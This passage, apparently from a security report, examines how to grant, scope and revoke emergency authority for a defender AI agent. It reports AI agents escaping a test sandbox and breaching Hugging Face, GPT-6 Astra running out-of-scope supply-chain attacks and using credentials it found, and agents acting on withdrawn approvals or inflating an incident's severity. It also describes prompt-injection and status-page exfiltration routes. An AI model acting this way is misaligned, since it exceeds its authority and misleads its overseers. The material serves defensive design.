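Early renewal lets the leases survive an outage shorter than 15 seconds. In a longer outage, the agent cannot isolate pay-7 even if the engineer wants it to. An intruder who can flood or disable the issuer can therefore stop the agent from responding, and such a failure is most likely during an attack. The control service could accept requests whenever it cannot reach the revocation service, but an intruder who had stolen a grant could then cut that connection and keep using the grant after it was revoked.

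Break-glass accounts involve the same choice. Microsoft favors a permanent role. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a company that works on temporary data access, recommends that these accounts have no standing permissions, require approval from several people, and be activated by software for a short preset period. This leaves less for a thief to use, but it works only if the approval and activation system survives the attack.

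Macaroons avoid much of the problem if the service that carries out the action also keeps the revocation record. Birgisson and colleagues suggest storing each grant's root key in a database, so that deleting one row revokes the grant. The control service must be running to isolate anything, so looking up a row in its own database adds little risk. The engineer does need a way to reach that service to revoke a grant. With public-key tokens that many services accept, she would have to tell every service about the revocation.

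*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a different compromise for agents that start other agents. A parent agent periodically sends its descendants proof that it is still active, and a service checks this proof with a stored key and its own clock, so it needs no network check. If the proofs stop, the descendants lose their authority after a limited period, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) calls the "zombie window." However, an intruder who silences the parent also disables its descendants.

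*Optional Traps* (2026) tested online revocation at a gateway that handled all the agents' requests. The gateway revoked any agent that used a planted fake credential. Three attacking agents lost access on first use, between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving the credential, and the gateway refused their next 58 requests. Other agents kept their access because each had its own identity. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the planted one instead and lost its access too. A defender AI searching through an intruder's files could easily make the same mistake.

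A 30-minute token with a budget of one seems better for the right to isolate pay-7. At worst, a thief could isolate one host once, whereas losing the right during an outage could leave the intruder connected. Leases suit log reading better because each extra minute of access can expose more data.

### Withdrawing what the agent passed on

By 02:05 the agent may have given the scheduler a right to isolate pay-7. In cascading revocation, withdrawing a parent grant cancels all grants derived from it. The caretaker does this inside one program. Deleting a macaroon's root key has the same effect, because the scheduler's macaroon depends on the same key. The engineer can therefore cancel the scheduler's macaroon without knowing it exists, but she cannot cancel it alone by deleting the key.

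Other systems record which agent created which. *xChk* (2026) describes one in production. When an operator deletes a parent agent, the system finds the agent's descendants and revokes them and their keys.

Restoring a withdrawn grant may also restore the grants delegated from it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) compares cascading revocation, which deletes those descendant grants, with a version that leaves them dormant. If they are left dormant, and the engineer withdraws the agent's authority at 02:05 and restores it at 02:15, the scheduler's old right also comes back, and she may not remember that it existed. Deletion is safer for an emergency grant, since the agent can always delegate again.

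Cascading can also remove too much. If the payments team separately gave the scheduler permission to isolate pay-7, canceling everything the scheduler holds would remove that permission too. *VERA* (2026) instead withdraws a particular delegation and keeps an agent active if it still has another valid line of authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a correct cascade can miss a message, reservation or prepared operation that an agent has already passed to a program outside the tree. If the scheduler has queued an isolation with the control service, canceling the scheduler's grant does not remove the isolation from the queue.

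### Between the check and the action

Stefan and Mitchell's caretaker failed because the forwarder checked for permission, lost it, and then acted. With an AI agent, minutes can pass between the check and the action. The engineer approves the isolation at 02:06, and the scheduler waits for the current batch of payments. She withdraws her approval at 02:08. The batch clears at 02:09, and if nothing checks for approval again, pay-7 goes offline.

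Checking grants before each step shortens the time a revoked grant still works. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents' actions on computers and other devices. In its tests, a revocation arrived after the system had queued a file read. The read finished under the old grant, but the system applied the current grants before creating the later write.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, puts the check at the commit, the last point at which a system can still withhold an action. The paper dates from July 2026, and the author has since revised it. Its rule, commit-time authorization, allows an action only if at least one complete justification for that exact action is valid at that moment. A complete justification includes:

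- a live grant that covers the whole action;
- any facts the approval relied on, which must still be true;
- any earlier steps the action depends on, which must be finished;
- a match between the request and what the grant allows, including its target and contents;
- a path to the action that nobody has canceled.

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the engineer approves isolating pay-7 under version 7 of the company's payment-routing plan. The plan then changes to version 8, and a colleague approves the isolation under the new version but then withdraws his approval. The first approval is still live, and the second approval's record names the current plan. A service that checked these two facts separately would isolate pay-7, but under Santos-Grueiro's rule it would refuse, because neither approval is both live and tied to the current plan.

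The service must make this check and carry out the action in one indivisible operation. This is harder when one service holds approvals and another controls hosts, because the approval can change after the host service has read it. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived permission to perform the exact action once, which the host service uses up as it acts.

If the engineer withdraws her approval after the approval service issues a reservation, the reservation remains valid until it expires. It is in effect a very short offline token, so the withdrawal takes effect after at most the reservation's lifetime plus twice the allowed clock error. In tests with two services on separate cloud machines and 16 simultaneous workers, 96.75 percent of independent requests finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. Reservations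 can therefore be far shorter than the one-minute leases, but a host that takes several seconds to disconnect would need a longer reservation.

Santos-Grueiro proved the rule's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The 139 theorems include a proof that every action in the log had a complete, valid justification when the service carried it out. The proof assumes that no action bypasses the service, that approval services are honest and use unique identifiers, and that the company's policy lists every relevant fact. If the policy omitted the condition "the backup host is working", for example, the service would isolate pay-7 even after the backup had failed. The proof does not cover recovery from a crash or show that the actual software follows the model.

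Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain, an existing framework for building agents. It can pause an agent's tool call for a person to approve, but it does not check again whether the approval still holds when the call runs. In the experiment, five models worked on records in a ticketing system, and Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the record before the calls ran. The unmodified framework carried out all 28 unauthorized writes, in 23 runs that reached the change. With the added check, the services refused the same 28. After the refusals, the four larger models always read the current state before trying again, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

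This is strong evidence of a gap in the framework, but it doesn't test the models' judgment, because they had no turn between the change and the write. In a wider test on LangChain, the check also refused some writes because the policy tied each approval to the whole record and an unrelated field had changed. A similarly broad policy for pay-7 could block an urgent isolation because someone had edited the host's description.

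A separate study tested whether models notice when an approval no longer holds. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each of 18 tasks was run under two different changes made by a script, which withdrew the approval or altered a condition during the task. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the task without authority when no protective check was in place.

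| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The agents were less careless than the first column suggests. In 22 of the 36 silent cases, no tool they had could reveal the change, so they could not have finished the task with authority. In the other 14, reading the current state would have revealed it, but the four models other than Fable still finished without authority in 8 to 13 cases. A notice worked much better than a status tool for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the status in 34 of 36 runs. Telling the agent that its grant has ended is therefore worthwhile, but a notice can arrive after the agent has sent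 its request, as happened in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice.

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many requests under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless security work. Anyone building a defender AI could face the same problem. The tasks were synthetic, and each model attempted each combination of task, change and signal once. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages of the approval service or denial-of-service attacks, so the study does not show how the design performs in the conditions an emergency grant is meant for.

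### A task still running at the deadline

Suppose the scheduler isolates pay-7 in three steps. It stops new payments, waits for the current batch to clear, and cuts the network connections. At 02:30 it has finished only the first step.

If the control service refuses the last step, pay-7 takes no payments but still sends data to the intruder, which is worse than leaving it alone or isolating it fully. Withdrawal may also come too late. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. The service carrying out the request has to cooperate, and the workflow should keep a record of the request and its authorization until the outcome is known. Otherwise a second agent might repeat an isolation already under way.

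Automatic extension would let the scheduler finish, but a stuck task would keep its authority indefinitely, and an intruder on pay-7 might hold the batch open on purpose. The engineer could approve every extension instead, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many such requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. If the company allows extensions, it should allow only one, of a few minutes, and only for a step that has already begun.

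It is better to order the steps so that the grant can expire between any two of them without harm. The scheduler could wait for a gap between batches, which changes nothing, and then ask the control service to stop payments and cut the connections in one operation. If the grant expires before that operation, pay-7 is unchanged, and if it expires afterwards, the host is already isolated. The agent also needs a permitted action to take after a refusal. In one of Santos-Grueiro's software-publishing tests, agents lost permission to publish to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet instead published to a separately approved staging copy, which the instructions had named as the fallback. For pay-7, the fallback could be a report to the engineer listing what was finished.

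Some repairs can do harm if they stop partway. Replacing the passwords on a hundred machines can lock people out if the grant expires after fifty, so the company would need a bounded extension or a smaller grant for each machine. Undoing the work is only a partial remedy, since it cannot bring back failed payments or data that has already left. The company also has to decide, before it writes the grant, what state each host should be in when the grant ends. A leaking payments server should probably stay isolated, while a machine that controls hospital equipment may need to stay connected.

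## What a correctly scoped agent can still do

The agent can still cause harm even if the pay-7 grant names the correct host and key, allows only the actions the job needs, and ends on time. The grant governs only the requests that a reference monitor checks, and the monitor checks them only against the grant's limits.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest way to limit an agent is to state the limits in its instructions. The company could tell the defender AI to touch only pay-7 while giving it a credential that opens everything. Many developers do roughly this by default, because the frameworks that connect models to tools leave authorization to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test agent in LangGraph, a widely used framework, and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three checked the agent's calls against a grant unless the developer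 added that step. The Model Context Protocol does better because each token works for only one server, but it can't narrow a right when one agent passes it to another. Dantuluri and Sundi cite independent work that reached much the same conclusion about some of these frameworks.

One proposal is to judge an agent system on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A limit in the prompt then gives no protection, because the model would have to enforce it. A reference monitor still works, because it compares the request with the grant without consulting the model.

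Limits in a prompt can also fail without an attacker. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond the scope of a security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed such attacks.

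Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even in runs where it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A defender AI that messages the on-call engineer at 02:06 could also mistake an automatic acknowledgment for approval, but a control service that requires a signed approval would not accept it.

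The test conditions limit what can be concluded from these rates. AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model that breaks rules less often overall can still break them more often in one kind of situation. The condition with the classifiers off is especially relevant to a defender AI, because a company may ask its supplier to relax them so that they don't block its security work.

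In an earlier AISI exercise, according to OpenAI, agents had to break into a simulated network, and the prompt specified which networks were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI had also given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It later identified 19 events in which agents acted against real people or organizations. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that most involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and he found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled classifiers. He is right about the design. A reference monitor would have blocked those requests regardless of what the models treated as in scope, provided every request had to pass through it.

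### Other credentials within reach

In spring 2026 a practitioner reported that an AI agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds. Nobody could recover the backups, because the same credentials gave access to both the database and the backup store. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the account is self-reported but that any company can test itself for the flaw. The operator thought of the backups as separate, but one identity could reach both resources, so the agent needed no additional permission to delete the backups. A warning in the prompt would not have changed the agent's permissions.

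A narrow token has the same weakness, because it limits what the holder can do with that token but not with other credentials. If the machine that runs the defender AI also stores an administrator's key for nightly updates, the control service will reject a request to isolate pay-8 made with the agent's token but accept the same request made with the key. The agent may also get around the limit indirectly. Jarmak's examples include taking on a backup administrator's role, editing the policy that assigns roles, and asking a helper service with broad rights to act for it. An inventory that lists only the tools in the agent's prompt misses all of these routes.

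A defender AI is unusually likely to find credentials, because it reads the logs and files of machines that an intruder may have searched for them. Models sometimes use the credentials they find. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which reviewers' systems flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, despite its lower total.

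An agent may also be able to obtain a credential that nobody left exposed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, started with network access to a simulated company and no account on its systems. In every completed run they recovered an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that attackers can often use in its place. AISI had set them this task, their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI had intended. A defender AI has no such instruction, but the result means that a network connection to a machine can amount to authority over it. The agent's own machine should therefore be able to connect only to the control service, the log store and whatever runs the model.

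Jarmak recommends testing the boundary in both directions. For pay-7, the company would rehearse with a harmless test host before any incident:

- Without an emergency grant, the agent tries to isolate the test host, and the control service must refuse.
- With a grant for the test host, the isolation must succeed.
- With the same grant, the agent tries to isolate a neighboring host, delete logs and change a backup, using every credential it can find, and each attempt must fail.

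The company has to repeat the rehearsal after any change to a role or a tool, since either could open a new route. Some platforms offer only coarse permissions. The only way the practitioner who lost the database found to separate destructive requests from legitimate ones sent through the same interface was to have a person approve each call. Jarmak suggests putting a service with a few fixed operations in front of such a platform, which would act as a facet. No credential the agent can reach, even through escalation, should allow it to delete backups or shorten their retention period.

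### Evidence that the intruder wrote

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI model will read. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes a case in the Cline project, which makes a coding tool with millions of users. An agent whose only task was to sort incoming issue reports shared credentials with the system that publishes releases. Injected instructions compromised the agent and led to an unauthorized release. Separate credentials would have prevented the release but not the injection, because the agent had to read what strangers wrote to do its job.

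An intruder on pay-7 can add lines to the log, choose file names and leave comments in scripts, and the defender AI has to examine all of them as evidence.

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to instructions planted in tool output, in memory that agents share, or in messages from other agents. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, respectively. A reference monitor blocked every one. In a longer exchange, Qwen proposed a forbidden transmission, was refused, and proposed it again. The rates don't carry over to pay-7, because these models are far weaker than those a company would choose for network defense and the planted text sat in emails, contracts and code comments instead of logs. The monitor's refusals do carry over, because they don't depend on the model.

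What remains is everything an intruder can achieve by influencing how the agent uses its valid rights. This is the confused deputy at a smaller scale. A planted line could bring about an isolation at a bad moment, as with the facet, and several other outcomes are possible:

- Forged signs that someone has stolen the payments key could lead the agent to revoke it.
- Thousands of junk log entries could use up the agent's 40 log reads before it reaches the lines that matter.
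- A note that the outgoing data is an approved transfer to a new backup provider could lead the agent to close the alert and do nothing.

The last, failing to act, is the hardest to deal with, because a reference monitor can only allow or refuse requests. If the agent decides not to isolate pay-7, the monitor has nothing to check and its log shows nothing unusual.

AgentCap's rule against taking sensitive arguments from untrusted text doesn't help here either. The grant already fixes the host and the key, so the planted text influences only whether and when the agent acts. The company needs evidence the intruder cannot write, such as traffic records kept by the network equipment, and it could require the agent to cite that evidence when isolating a host or closing an alert. It could also have a separate agent, with no right to act, read the logs and return answers in a fixed form, such as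 the destination address and the amount of data sent. An intruder could still falsify those answers but could not pass along a paragraph of instructions.

The engineer is exposed to the same text indirectly, through the agent's summary. If the agent has accepted the intruder's account of events and she approves an isolation based on that summary, her approval adds little protection. She needs to see some of the independent records herself.

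### Secrets that leave by a permitted route

The rights to isolate and revoke change things, while the right to read logs lets the agent collect information, and a grant like G1 says nothing about where that information may go next. DelegateGuard, the system Tran-Truong and colleagues built, adds this limit. Each of its grants has seven parts:

```
(holder, purpose, labels, operations, destinations, depth, revoked)
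```

Labels describe the kinds of data the holder may move, and destinations, which the paper calls sinks, are the places it may send them. Compared with AgentCap's grant, this one lacks a call budget, and the prototype also leaves out an expiry time, which Tran-Truong and colleagues say a company could add. A grant that governs the movement of pay-7's log data might be:

```
holder:        defender
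purpose:       alert-0200/contain
labels:        pay-7-logs
operations:    read, transmit, delegate
destinations:  engineer, status-page
depth:         1
revoked:       no
```

The status page is the public page where the company tells customers about outages. When the agent proposes to send something, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant, that the stated purpose falls under the granted one, and that the operation, the labels and the destination are on the grant's lists. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. If the agent tries to send log lines to an unknown address, the monitor refuses because the address isn't listed. If the agent tries to give the scheduler a grant that includes that address, the monitor refuses to create the grant because it would be broader than its parent grant.

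A trusted program called the adapter writes the first grant by filling in a template for the task, with no input from the model. The systems that supply the data are supposed to label it. The prototype is weaker because, in the tests, the agent declared the labels on what it sent, so a hijacked agent could leave them off.

The basic test had 45 attacked cases, one for each combination of five office workflows, the three places for planted instructions and three attacker goals: sending data to an outside destination, creating a broader grant, and acting after revocation. With scripted requests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless counterparts. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a check that the software follows its rules, since any correct monitor would refuse these requests.

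A second test used Qwen2.5-7B agents that exchanged free-form messages and could retry once after a refusal. It also had 45 attacked cases, but it varied how the agents worked together instead of the attacker's goal. Secrets leaked in 38 cases (84.4%) without a monitor and in 9 (20%) with DelegateGuard, under which the agents also completed all 45 harmless tasks. The monitor stopped every leak in four of the five workflows. The nine remaining leaks were all nine cases of the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read.

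A further test ran whole workflows with scripted agents and compared DelegateGuard with simpler controls:

| Control | Share of attacks that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 0.20 | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may go to which destination | 0.20 | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 20% |
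| DelegateGuard | 0.20 | 100% |

A fixed list of allowed destinations reduced leakage as much as DelegateGuard did, so most of the reduction doesn't require capabilities. Capabilities helped in ten other cases, where DelegateGuard blocked attempts that the list allowed. In five, a worker tried to send its result after the user had canceled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. The cancellation cases matter for emergency grants, which someone may withdraw while agents are still working.

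The protection also depends on the adapter. When the researchers added one outside destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded. An incident template could easily end up with a similar entry, such as an upload address for an outside forensics firm.

Proposition 1 in the paper explains why the nine leaks persisted. It concerns any monitor that decides by looking at the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores what a message contains and how long it is. If such a monitor permits a destination that an outsider can observe, then an agent can deliver any secret to that outsider with the monitor's permission. The proof is short, and the status page illustrates it:

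1. The company wants the agent to be able to post "Card payments are delayed", so the monitor must permit a post by this holder, for this purpose, with this label, to this destination.
2. An intruder takes over the agent, which posts the same sentence followed by a customer's card number from the log.
3. Everything the monitor looks at is the same in both posts, so it must give the same answer, and it permits the second.
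4. The intruder reads the status page.

Better labels don't solve this problem. If the system marks everything the agent writes after reading the logs as log data, the company can either allow that label on the status page, which permits both posts, or forbid it, which blocks both. To avoid this, the company needs to examine the content or limit the quantity, and Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with such controls.

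In one test, a content filter that recognized the secret itself still blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required sending the secret to someone entitled to it. A company can protect a status page with less disruption by having the agent choose from five prepared messages instead of writing free text. Each choice conveys about 2.3 bits of information, so the agent would need more than twenty posts to leak a sixteen-digit card number, and a limit of three posts would prevent that.

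The proposition doesn't depend on the quality of the experiments, which used small models and mostly invented data. Its weak point in practice is the word "observable". The researchers found no leaks when they treated every permitted destination as internal, but during an intrusion the company can't be sure which internal destinations the intruder can read. If he has access to the engineer's chat channel, he can read any detailed report the agent sends her there.

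### Permitted actions outside the assignment

Grants limited to one task are still unusual. More often, a role permits many actions, and a rota or ticket assigns responsibility for them. Someone with production access who restarts another team's service unasked has broken no technical rule, but has made an unauthorized change. Kanchi tested whether AI agents stay within what they are authorized to do when the system permits more.

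Each run had two agents based on the same model. In one setting each had to complete a software release, and in the other each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline. Written instructions told each agent which release or incident was its own, but its role let it change either. No agent was hijacked or told to interfere. A fixed program read the logs and counted a violation whenever an agent changed the other's work.

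The main experiment used the release setting and ran each of three models 52 times per condition. No agent acted on the other's release when its options didn't list that action, even though the tool for it was always available. When the options listed the action and stated its effect, and the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, GLM-5 interfered in 18 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. When each agent's reward depended only on its own result and the options listed the action without its effect, none interfered. A company that runs several defender AIs should therefore avoid ranking them against each other and leave actions on other agents' incidents out of the options it shows them.

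The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 combined runs. Their stated reasons were mostly harm and fairness, and much less often the assignment, so they might still take an out-of-scope action that looked harmless. Kanchi cautions that the samples are small and that Opus 5.5 may have recognized the test.

Kanchi then put a reference monitor in front of the agents in the incident setting, which refused any action on an incident outside the caller's assignment. Each condition had 40 runs, and both agents could meet their deadlines if neither interfered. Without the monitor, Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 runs and DeepSeek in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 and 14 runs, respectively. With the monitor, neither model acted on the other agent's incident, and the other agent never missed its deadline. A smaller AI model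 acting as judge also blocked every such action, but the other agent still missed its deadline in one run.

In that run, both agents needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the highest severity. The first agent took the slot by raising its own incident's severity above what the facts warranted. Neither the monitor nor the judge flagged the change, because an agent may update its own incident. Such misreports were rare, with five across all the runs that had a monitor or judge. For pay-7, the equivalent would be an agent that marks its alert critical and draws the engineer away from a worse one. The company can prevent this kind of misreport by calculating severity from measurements the agent doesn't supply, such as the volume of outgoing data.

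Kanchi argues that companies cannot avoid the underlying problem by fitting permissions to each task, because permissions belong to roles and change slowly, while assignments change hourly, and "no organization re-issues access policies per ticket." The paper offers no data for this, and other work suggests otherwise. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker issues a narrowed token for each sub-task in about 5 microseconds. Noyan's classifier chooses permissions for each task without a person, though it fell short of Noyan's own standard for real use. Issuing a grant for each task therefore takes little time, but choosing its contents reliably is still unsolved.

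Kanchi's own monitor also weakens the claim. It read the record of assignments to enforce a separate limit for each incident, without changing anyone's role. Kanchi says that the permissions remain broader than the assignment. This is true of the role, but an agent that can act only through the monitor cannot use the extra permissions. The monitor needs an accurate, machine-readable record, and the experiment supplied a clean one. Kanchi expects enforcement to be harder when ownership is ambiguous or changes partway through. At 02:00 the record for pay-7 is simple, with one alert, one host and one agent. It becomes less simple at 02:10 if the agent finds the stolen payments key in use on a host that belongs to somebody else's incident.

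## Why open-ended defense outgrows a fixed scope

The pay-7 grant is enough for an incident confined to pay-7. Suppose instead that the agent reads pay-7's logs and isolates the host at 02:06, which stops the data from flowing out, but the logs show that the program sending the data arrived on Monday evening in an ordinary software release. The release came from the company's build server, build-2, which turns source code into finished programs and installs them on other machines, and the agent has no right to inspect build-2.

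The engineer is awake, so she lets the agent read that server's records and then, a few minutes later, those of the identity system. This is the service that signs people and programs in and records what each may do. By 02:27 the agent has learned a good deal, and its 02:00 grant covers almost none of what should happen next:

| Time | What the agent finds | Rights missing from the 02:00 grant |
|---|---|---|
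| 02:07 | The harmful program came from build-2 | Read build-2's records; stop it from installing software |
| 02:13 | build-2 has installed software on 60 hosts since Monday | Read the logs of all 60 and isolate any that are sending data |
| 02:20 | The account that started the build is two days old, and an administrator who is on vacation appears to have created it | Read every recent sign-in and role change; suspend both accounts |
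| 02:27 | The administrator's account has opened the file that holds the identity system's signing key | Replace the key, end all open sessions and remove any role the intruder assigned |

Nobody could have written the right-hand column at 02:00, because the company had only a host name, an unknown address and an unusual volume of traffic, none of which pointed to a build server. The agent learned of each need only by using a right it had received for the previous step.

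A careful engineer might have included build-2 in the grant, since she knows that it installs software on pay-7. By the same reasoning, she would also have included the backup system, the monitoring system, the identity system, and the laptop of everyone who maintains the payments service. A grant over everything that can change pay-7 is close to the administrator role that the small grant was meant to replace.

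The intruder could also have planted any of these findings, for example to stop the company from installing software, including the repair.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for developers to share. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' skill. The agents escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them.

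When Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were behind the intrusion. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

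The agents got in through a worker, a program that Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets. One dataset's settings pointed the worker to files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned them, including access tokens and its own source code. Another dataset contained a command hidden in a field that the worker evaluated as a template, so the worker ran it. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one node, a cluster machine that runs many programs at once.

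Most of the spread took place on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the times, in UTC:

- At 19:53 an agent started a program with access to a node's whole disk, and from there it spread across eleven nodes.
- At 21:23 it joined the node to the company's private network with a key it had found. By the next day it could reach 181 devices there.
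- At 22:43 a stolen credential made it an administrator of several clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and a setup error had put the connector's account in a group with unlimited rights.

The agents also took credentials for changing the company's source code and a signing key they could use to make valid identity tokens. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says they gained administrator access to several clusters in under 13 hours.

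The two companies' accounts differ on how far this went, and both have an interest in the answer. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a highly privileged program in another. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings.

The damage was small given how much access the agents had. They read five datasets that appear to hold test solutions, along with records of searches, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published software. A Hugging Face team member told Fortune (2026) that every destructive cloud command the agent sent included a setting that only simulates the command, which an intruder who wanted to do harm could have left out.

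Hugging Face also used AI in its defense. Models that sort its security alerts connected the signs of the intrusion, but according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system rated them too low to alert the staff on duty, which delayed the response. Once alerted, the security team shut down the component that evaluated the templates and cut off access to the internal network. AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

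In these accounts, the agents read and sorted, while the staff shut systems down and replaced credentials. The case is therefore good evidence of how much authority a response can need, but not of how an AI would use it.

### Four causes

When the first alert arrives, nobody knows which machines the intruder has reached. Reading logs helps but may not settle the question. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The intruding agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across its systems, and responders struggled to tell it from real malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. ZenML adds that Hugging Face replaced network keys, cloud keys, database credentials and signing keys even for clusters the agents had not directly entered.

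The response therefore had to cover every system that might be affected, not just those that were. In the pay-7 incident, the company might have to rebuild all 60 hosts that received software from build-2, even if the intruder had used only three. A grant limited to machines with proven damage would be too narrow for that work.

A complete list of affected machines would also go out of date, because the intruder chooses where to go next. When the agent isolates pay-7 at 02:06, the intruder sees the connection drop and can move from build-2 to a machine that isn't in any log the agent has read.

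The agents at Hugging Face adapted in this way. Elastic, a security software company, notes that the agents first tried to make workers fetch data from remote addresses. A list of approved addresses blocked this, so they turned to files on the worker's own machine, which the list did not cover. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, contrasts this with traditional malware, which usually follows fixed instructions. A scope written in advance works better against such malware because the defender can find out what it will do next.

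An intruder's speed makes the problem worse. Hugging Face's timeline has 7,677 actions on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. At that pace, an intruder would take about 27 more actions if an engineer needed five minutes to approve a wider grant. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so this number overstates the intruder's progress. But an intruder who can make thousands of failed attempts needs only a few to succeed, and the defender cannot predict which ones will.

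Finding the intruder also requires much broader read access than stopping him on one host. A host must be examined to know that it is clean, so an agent that may read only the hosts already known to be affected will not find the others. Elastic's list of useful records for this intrusion includes the programs that start on each machine, requests for secrets in the clusters, uses of cloud provider keys, and lookups of internet addresses. Elastic benefits from a long list, but the agents in this intrusion did pass through all of these layers.

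Some of the records Hugging Face needed were outside the company. The attacking agents ran their campaign from a third party's sandbox, an isolated environment for testing code, which they had taken over. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered part of their logs from that sandbox and used them to reconstruct what they did. Even if it had foreseen this need early, it could not have given its own agents a right to someone else's computer.

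Broad read access is also more dangerous than it seems, because the logs contained stolen credentials. The intruders had compressed and scrambled much of the data they took. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up once the responders had worked out the scrambling key. Hugging Face's agents ended up with more of the company's secrets than a casual reader of the same logs would have found. Models sometimes use credentials they come across, so permission to read every log can let them do much more than read.

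The remaining cause is that removing an intruder may require power over identities. Suspending the account that started the build on build-2 is a narrow action, but it achieves little if the intruder can create another account, and even less if he has the identity system's signing key. At Hugging Face the agents had such a key, so canceling stolen tokens one at a time would not have kept them out. The company had to replace the key, and replacing a signing key can invalidate everyone's tokens, including those of staff and any defender AI.

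The company must also undo the intruder's role assignments, which requires permission to change roles. An agent that can remove the administrator role from the intruder's account can usually remove it from the engineer's. The company could restrict the agent to a list of accounts, but someone would first have to know which accounts the intruder controls.

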